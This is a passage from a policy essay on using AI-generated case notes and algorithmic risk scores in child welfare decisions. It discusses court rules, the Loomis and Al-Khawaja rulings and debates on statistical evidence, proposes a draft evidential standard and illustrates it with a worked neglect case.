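Researchers have also tested whether language models can follow a family's progress through years of case notes. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping some families under supervision too long. Each family had a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger.

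The researchers used software that groups texts by topic to compare the goals in the plans with the subjects of the notes. They then had Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from 2024, pick out the notes relevant to a family's goals, and compared its choices with their own labels. They ran the model on local computers because the notes were sensitive.

Moon and colleagues found that the tools could help show where a case was progressing or had departed from its plan. But the tools failed to detect changes that took professional judgement to recognise, where social workers would most have wanted help. For example, a model might easily find the note confirming that the father finished his anger management course, but fail to connect three notes, written months apart, that describe the children going quiet whenever he comes home.

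Newer and larger models might do better, though this study cannot show how much. But no model can recover what a worker never wrote down. If an AI tool wrote the original notes and left out the children's silence because transcripts do not record silence, a second tool summarising those notes cannot report it either.

### What courts and regulators require

In the family courts of England and Wales, a rule that predates AI writing tools requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The statement must also separate what the witness knows first-hand from what they learned elsewhere, and give the source of the latter. A social worker who signs an assessment that a chatbot wrote would struggle to meet the first requirement. Under the second, a social worker who repeats a fact from an AI summary should say where it came from.

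In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria's 2024 guidelines on AI ask witnesses to make sure that their statements reflect their own knowledge and words. In February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales went further and barred the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements. It also requires witnesses to confirm in their affidavits that they did not use AI that way. Most child protection cases start in a separate Children's Court, which issues its own practice notes.

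These rules govern the final statement more than the notes behind it. A social worker could write a statement herself and still rely on a generated note of a visit from eight months earlier. A lawyer can question her about the note in court, but she may no longer remember the visit, or may have left the job, as the Victorian worker did. The judge may not read every note, and guidance for judges in England and Wales lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, provided the judge takes care to ensure the summary is accurate.

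Social Work England, the profession's regulator, requires social workers to keep accurate records that document how they reach their decisions. This requirement also covers notes drafted by AI, but it gives little guidance on how to check them or when not to use AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for clear guidance on using AI in statutory processes, according to Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026).

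### How a sole-basis rule should treat generated text

A sole-basis rule should cover generated text as well as scores and predictions. It should also require staff to mark generated text when they put it in the file, because reviewers cannot reliably identify it afterwards, as the Victorian department discovered. A general notice that "AI may have assisted with this document" would soon appear on almost everything and tell readers very little. A more useful label would show whether the tool transcribed speech, reworded the worker's notes or wrote an assessment. The consultant Hall (2026) suggests that records should also preserve who said what, what someone inferred and what changed along the way.

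The agency should keep the recording or original notes for as long as anyone may rely on the generated version. However, a mother may speak less freely if she knows that the council will keep a recording of her for years, and a violent partner could do great harm with it. Agencies could restrict access to recordings, or let families choose handwritten notes. Meers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 carers in England and divided them into four groups by their attitude to automated note-taking, from enthusiasts to those who resist it.

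When staff look for corroboration, they should treat a summary as part of the documents it summarises. The file in the example above would then contain only one source on the mother's mental health, and a social worker who wanted a second would have to talk to her or to someone who knew her. Staff could still use summaries to navigate a long file, but they should base decisions on the documents themselves. This should include decisions to close a case, since that is when a missing page causes harm.

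A worker's own observations should keep their full weight even if they appear in a generated note. If she corrects the tool's account of the mother's remark and adds that the baby was clean, fed and asleep, her addition is new evidence from someone who was there. The file should show which sentences are hers.

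## How an evidential standard could be written

Courts often need evidence that they do not fully trust, and they have developed ways of limiting its use without excluding it. An American case on risk scores at sentencing and a European one on absent witnesses are useful models. Both are established law, but only for criminal cases, so they would apply to decisions about children only by analogy.

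### Loomis and the warnings on a score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates an offender's risk of reoffending from one to ten. All three were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

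The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. A judge may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain what else independently supports the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a score must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies suggest they overrate the risk posed by minority offenders, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

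These limits are easy to get round. An offender who cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually go to prison, so a judge can use the score for a forbidden purpose and describe that purpose as a permitted one. The court also accepted the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. That may be true, but few judges defending a sentence would say otherwise.

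The independent support for the COMPAS score drew partly on the same facts as the score itself. The trial judge cited Loomis's criminal history and his record on supervision, but COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. The report listed twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody from parole.

Two justices who agreed with the result wanted clearer limits. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and noted that the court itself had struggled to learn how COMPAS worked. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that a high score will still make a lenient sentence much less likely, despite the warnings.

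### The "sole or decisive" rule

The European Convention on Human Rights gives criminal defendants the right to question the witnesses against them. From 1986, the European Court of Human Rights developed a rule that a conviction was unfair if it rested solely or decisively on evidence from a witness the defendant never had a chance to question. The UK Supreme Court objected that this could exclude reliable evidence just because it was important.

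In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights turned the rule into a three-question test. Was there a good reason for the witness's absence? Was the witness's statement the sole or decisive basis for the conviction? If so, were there enough safeguards to make up for the defence being unable to question the witness? "Decisive" means likely to determine the outcome, and the stronger the other evidence, the less likely the statement is to be decisive.

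Al-Khawaja was a doctor accused of indecently assaulting two patients, one of whom died before the trial. Her statement was decisive on one charge, but she had told two friends soon afterwards, and the other patient described a very similar assault. There was no evidence that the patients had colluded, and the defence could question the friends and the other patient. The court held that the trial was fair. Tahery's conviction for a stabbing depended on a statement from the only person who said they had seen him do it, who was too frightened to testify. The judge had carefully warned the jury about the statement, but the court held that no warning could make up for the missing cross-examination. It awarded Tahery €6,000, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Use of hearsay evidence does not automatically prevent a fair trial* (2011).

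In *Schatschaschwili v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights later extended the search for safeguards beyond sole or decisive evidence. Even the dissenting judges agreed that it should cover untested evidence that "carried significant weight". This avoids a rule that gives strong safeguards for decisive evidence and none for evidence that falls just short of it.

A risk score resembles a statement from an absent witness because nobody can cross-examine the source. An agency can do something similar in a limited way by running the model again with one fact changed, but the family loses that chance too if the method is secret. The most useful idea in these cases is that more important evidence needs stronger safeguards. A court can take months to weigh those safeguards, whereas a social worker may have an afternoon, so a standard for agencies needs simpler rules.

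### Whether group statistics can justify a finding about one person

In the earlier example, adding the tool's flag to a visitor's observation raised the chance of serious harm from 24 to 65 per cent, past the "more likely than not" threshold. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a court should let a statistic make that difference.

L. Jonathan Cohen's best-known example, from *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, 499 of whom paid. There are no tickets or other records. The chance that any given spectator got in without paying is 50.1 per cent, yet most people think the organisers should not win a lawsuit against a spectator on that basis. If that probability were enough, they could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

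Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the figures lack a causal connection to what the particular spectator did. By contrast, a witness who reports seeing a man climb the fence normally does so because he climbed it. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) proposed a related test, sensitivity, which evidence passes if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. A risk score based on old records fails this test for an assault alleged to have happened last week, because the score would be the same either way. They also argued that people have less reason to obey the law if courts punish them for what others in their group do.

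Frederick Schauer defended the use of generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). People believe an eyewitness because witnesses with a clear view are usually right, which is also a fact about a group. Courts convict on DNA evidence too, although its strength depends on how rare a profile is in the population. Thomson's supporters can reply that the suspect's body left the DNA, so there is a causal connection and the statistic only measures its strength. But rejecting accurate statistics still has drawbacks, which in child protection may include injuries to children.

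The case against using statistics is stronger for findings about the past than for predictions. Nobody can observe future neglect, so every forecast depends on what happened in similar cases. The Wisconsin warning that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual would, if taken literally, also rule out a judge's own forecast. English care law already separates findings of fact from predictions, so a score might help a court with the forecast but not with establishing the facts it is based on.

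### Green's objection to human oversight

Requiring a person to check a tool can make a bad tool seem acceptable. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 such policies and found that people generally cannot do the checking the policies expect. The promise of oversight still helps governments adopt flawed tools, and it shifts blame from the officials and companies responsible to the worker at the end of the process.

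Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the tool.

Evidence on human oversight is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to step in when an algorithm's recommendations were least accurate. But Allegheny's workers often noticed scores that were too low, and the Colorado trial found fewer injuries when workers saw a score. These results show that oversight can work in some places, but not that it will work elsewhere, so Green wants each agency to test its own.

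Another reply is that delay also harms children. Coulthard and colleagues quote an ethical assessment of the Allegheny tool that warned of "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", because existing decisions are imperfect too. The US Administration for Children and Families takes a similar view. Its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that most agencies' manual risk tools predict poorly and favours wider use of computer models. The agency is also funding pilots in ten jurisdictions, according to its *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*. Green's proposal would allow pilots but require evidence from them before an agency used a tool routinely.

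Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, proposes lighter controls, under which staff make the final decision and states arrange independent review, public reporting, bias checks and repeated validation. Brodsky does not call for advance public approval or a minimum amount of other evidence. The proposal would also have states keep screened-out reports, which many states now delete or restrict. Keeping these reports could reveal a pattern of danger, but it would also preserve malicious ones, such as those from a hostile neighbour.

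### An experiment with two scores for one applicant

Lee and colleagues tested whether admissions officers at a selective American university were influenced by which of two models scored an applicant. The models were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different years of data. They gave different scores, on a ten-step scale, to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applications. Officers saw only one of the two scores, chosen at random, so the experiment did not test how staff respond when they see how uncertain a score is.

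Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected. But the results are also compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, because only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted.

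The officers may have ignored the scores or discounted small differences between them. The university also used no cut-offs, whereas in Allegheny a difference of a few points can make investigation the default. The finding that two equally good models disagreed about most individuals is more useful for a standard. It means that a family with a score of 19 might have scored 15 if the agency had trained its model on data from another year.

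### What children's rights bodies ask for

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds every UN member except the United States, which has not ratified it. Under it, children who can form their own views have a right to express those views on matters that affect them, and to be heard in court or administrative proceedings. Courts must be able to review any decision to separate a child from their parents against the parents' will.

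The UN committee that monitors the convention issues guidance called general comments, which are authoritative but not binding. General Comment 14 (2013) asks authorities to explain the facts behind a decision about a child, how they weighed those facts and, if they departed from the child's views, why. General Comment 25 (2021) warns that automated decisions can discriminate if they rest on biased or unfairly obtained data, and opposes routine, indiscriminate digital surveillance of children. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, asks for systems that are fair, explainable and accountable, and for children to help shape them.

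In *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) ask whether agencies in England should use machine learning at all before considering how to use it well. They identify three conditions that might make it unjustifiable: tight budgets, unprepared organisations, and existing cycles of poverty and discrimination. Their eight recommendations include national requirements for responsible design, consent-based practices and more attention to families' strengths. Consent would be a major change, because tools like Allegheny's score families without their permission.

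None of these bodies says how much other evidence a worker needs before acting on a score. An agency could still remove a child on weak evidence after publishing a clear leaflet about its model and consulting a panel of teenagers.

### A draft with eight components

The draft standard below combines existing law, published proposals and additions of its own, and the table separates the three. No legislature has enacted the standard as a whole.

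| Component | Established law | Published proposal | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Wisconsin's limits on scores at sentencing | Brodsky: tools support staff, who decide | A list of permitted decisions for each output |
| Independent evidence | Strasbourg's test for absent witnesses | None of those discussed here sets a minimum | A minimum that rises with severity |
| First judgement | None of the laws above requires it | Allegheny's standard procedure does | A time-stamped record |
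| Reasons | Wisconsin judges must give other support for a sentence | Abrahamson and the UN committee ask for fuller reasons | Reasons for agreeing with the output |
| Child's and family's views | The UN convention and English child protection law | UNICEF: involve children | A note of what difference the views made |
| Disclosure and challenge | EU right to an explanation of automated decisions | New York's Digital Fairness Act | The same right when a person decides |
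| Emergency action | Time limits on emergency protection in England | None of those discussed here covers outputs | A review of the output's part in the decision |
| Audit | Washington's rules on facial recognition | Green and Brodsky | Tests with deliberately false scores |

### Permitted uses and independent evidence

An agency would list the decisions that each output may influence and forbid its use in any others. Racine's use of graduation forecasts in a programme for disruptive pupils shows why such a rule is needed. Under the rule, staff may sometimes have to ignore useful information. An agency could evade it by listing a purpose as broad as "child safety", so the list should name actions, such as bringing forward a visit.

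The other evidence a decision needs would depend on how much harm a mistake could do:

| Decision | What the output may do | Minimum other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offer voluntary help | Be the only reason | None |
| Visit or investigate | Tip the decision | A specific concern about this child |
| Close a report | Support the decision | A person's assessment of the allegation |
| Apply to court | Prompt enquiries only | Two independent sources on the child's present care |
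| Remove a child | Nothing | Enough to meet the legal standard without the output |

The draft allows a score to be the deciding factor in whether to investigate, because the best evidence that scores help concerns their use in screening. For court applications, it uses the sensitivity test from philosophy, under which a source counts only if its evidence would probably have been different had the child been well cared for.

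Leaving out the score loses information. In the earlier calculation, two independent signs, each six times as likely when harm is real as when it is not, give a 65 per cent chance of harm without the score and about 92 per cent with it. The loss is smaller in practice because a court can still hear evidence about the past incidents behind the score.

The easiest way to evade the minimum is to count documents instead of sources, so staff should trace each item to the person who saw or heard something. Before a court application, a colleague who has not seen the algorithmic output should read the file with the output and anything derived from it removed, and judge whether the remaining evidence is enough. Such a review is easier to check than a Wisconsin judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the algorithmic output. The review would take several hours per case,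 so it would be impractical for every telephone report.

### A first judgement and reasons

Under the draft, a worker would record a provisional decision before opening the score. Auditors could then see how often the score changed a decision, and the worker's first view would remain independent evidence. But people may defend a view once they have reached it, as Douglas County's teams usually did. As a compromise, each worker could privately write one line after hearing the allegation, then see the score and discuss the case. None of the studies described above tested this order.

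The software could keep the score hidden until the worker submits that line. Workers could still guess the score from a family's long history, as some in Allegheny did, or type "undecided" every time. An audit would detect repeated "undecided" entries more easily than guessing.

Staff would also have to give a reason when they accept an output. Allegheny requires one only for screening out a high-risk report, which makes agreement easier. Overrides need reasons too. Coulthard and colleagues cite a study of a Californian family risk tool in which the predictions that practitioners had changed were no better than chance.

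If each reason takes three minutes to write, giving reasons for 10,000 reports a year would take 500 hours, more than a quarter of one full-time worker's year. Staff could evade the rule by pasting in "score consistent with concerns", so the form should ask for a fact that the model did not use. Wisconsin's corrections department expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. An agency could investigate if its own rate of disagreement were far from what it expected, but a fixed target would encourage staff to override scores just to meet it.

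### The family's account and its right to challenge

English law already requires a council investigating possible harm to find out the child's wishes and feelings, where practicable and consistent with the child's welfare, before deciding what to do. The draft would also require workers to record the family's explanation and how the child's and family's accounts affected the decision. A child may know that an aunt comes round every evening, which no database records. But children may say what a parent has told them to say, and telling a violent parent about a report may put someone in danger. Workers may therefore need to speak to the child alone or delay telling the parent. Workers could evade the requirement by recording the accounts and then ignoring them.

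Disclosure would cover the score, the main facts behind it and the effect of removing any fact the family disputes. Loomis could check 21 of the answers in his COMPAS report, but not how the tool weighted them. Coulthard and colleagues describe a more open tool, QRISK3, which calculates the risk of heart attack and stroke. Patients can use it on a phone to see how a change in blood pressure or weight would alter their result.

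An agency would have to protect callers' identities and could delay disclosure until the investigation ended, which makes the right to disclosure less useful to a family facing an urgent decision. If a court application came first, the agency would have to disclose the information with it. Because an agency might also avoid disclosure by saying that the score had no influence, the duty should apply whenever the software's log shows that someone opened the score. Agencies would need contracts that prevent suppliers from keeping the relevant information secret.

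### Emergencies and audits

English police can take a child at risk of significant harm into protection for up to 72 hours without a court order. A court's emergency order can last up to eight days and be extended once by up to seven. The draft would not change these powers, but if an algorithmic output prompted emergency action, someone uninvolved would have to review the action within 24 hours. The action would end if no other evidence supported it by then.

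The false gun alert at Kenwood High School shows why the reviewer must be able to stop the action and everyone must learn the result. A short deadline could still send a child back to a dangerous home before a doctor's findings arrive. The emergency exception also gives staff a reason to call ordinary cases emergencies so they can act first. Agencies should therefore publish how often they use the exception and how often the review confirms the danger.

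An audit must count missed children as well as false flags. In the earlier example, 200 of the 8,750 unflagged reports concerned a child suffering serious harm, so a random sample of 300 would include only about seven of them. A small county would need to pool its data with other counties. Visiting hundreds of families at random would be intrusive, but an agency could check later hospital records, as in the Colorado study. Those records would still omit neglect that never brought a child to hospital.

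As Green proposes, auditors could test oversight by giving staff closed cases with some deliberately false scores. They could also run a second, equally accurate model and report how many families would change category. Agencies could make the results look better by choosing a convenient outcome, such as removals, which high scores can help cause.

### One neglect report at three points

Suppose a neighbour tells an English council that Leah, aged four, is often at home in the evening with only her nine-year-old brother, Sam. A tool like Allegheny's gives the family a risk score of 19 out of 20, mainly because of three old reports. An AI summary includes the phrase "long-standing concerns about neglect".

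Before seeing the score, the worker writes "visit this week". After seeing it, she arranges a visit for the same evening and notes that the neighbour described young children alone at night. The draft standard allows this because the neighbour raised a specific concern and the score affects only the timing. Even if the score had been as low as 3, the worker could not have closed the report without assessing what the neighbour said.

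A colleague who has seen neither the score nor the summary makes the visit. She finds the children alone at seven o'clock with little food. Sam says he makes toast most nights. Their mother gets back from a cleaning job at eight and explains that her sister looked after them until moving away in the spring. She also says that two of the old reports came from a landlord who wanted her out. Without those two, the family's score would be 12. The council offers evening childcare and does not go to court.

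Six weeks later, the mother has used the childcare only twice. A clinic's records show that Leah has lost weight, and Sam's teacher reports that he arrives hungry and falls asleep in class. The clinic, the teacher and the visit count as three independent sources. A health visitor's letter does not count because it repeats the AI summary. A manager reads the file without the score, the summary or the letter and agrees that the council should apply to court. To obtain a care order, the council will have to prove the facts and show that Leah is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because her care falls below what a parent could reasonably be expected to give.

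The council also asks the court to remove Leah while the case continues. At this stage the court needs reasonable grounds to believe the legal test for a care order is met. It must also decide whether her safety or welfare requires separation now, and whether separation is proportionate. The aunt offers to move back in, and the clinic can weigh Leah every week, so the evidence that justified the application may not justify removal. If police had found the children alone at one in the morning with a gas ring burning, they could have taken them somewhere safe that night without needing a score.

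For a final decision, the council would have to compare the realistic options. Coulthard and colleagues describe how English courts expect social workers to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each "side by side". The score of 19 would help little because it does not estimate how Leah would fare in foster care or with her aunt. It is also a prediction that a court will remove her, so using it as a reason for removal would be circular.
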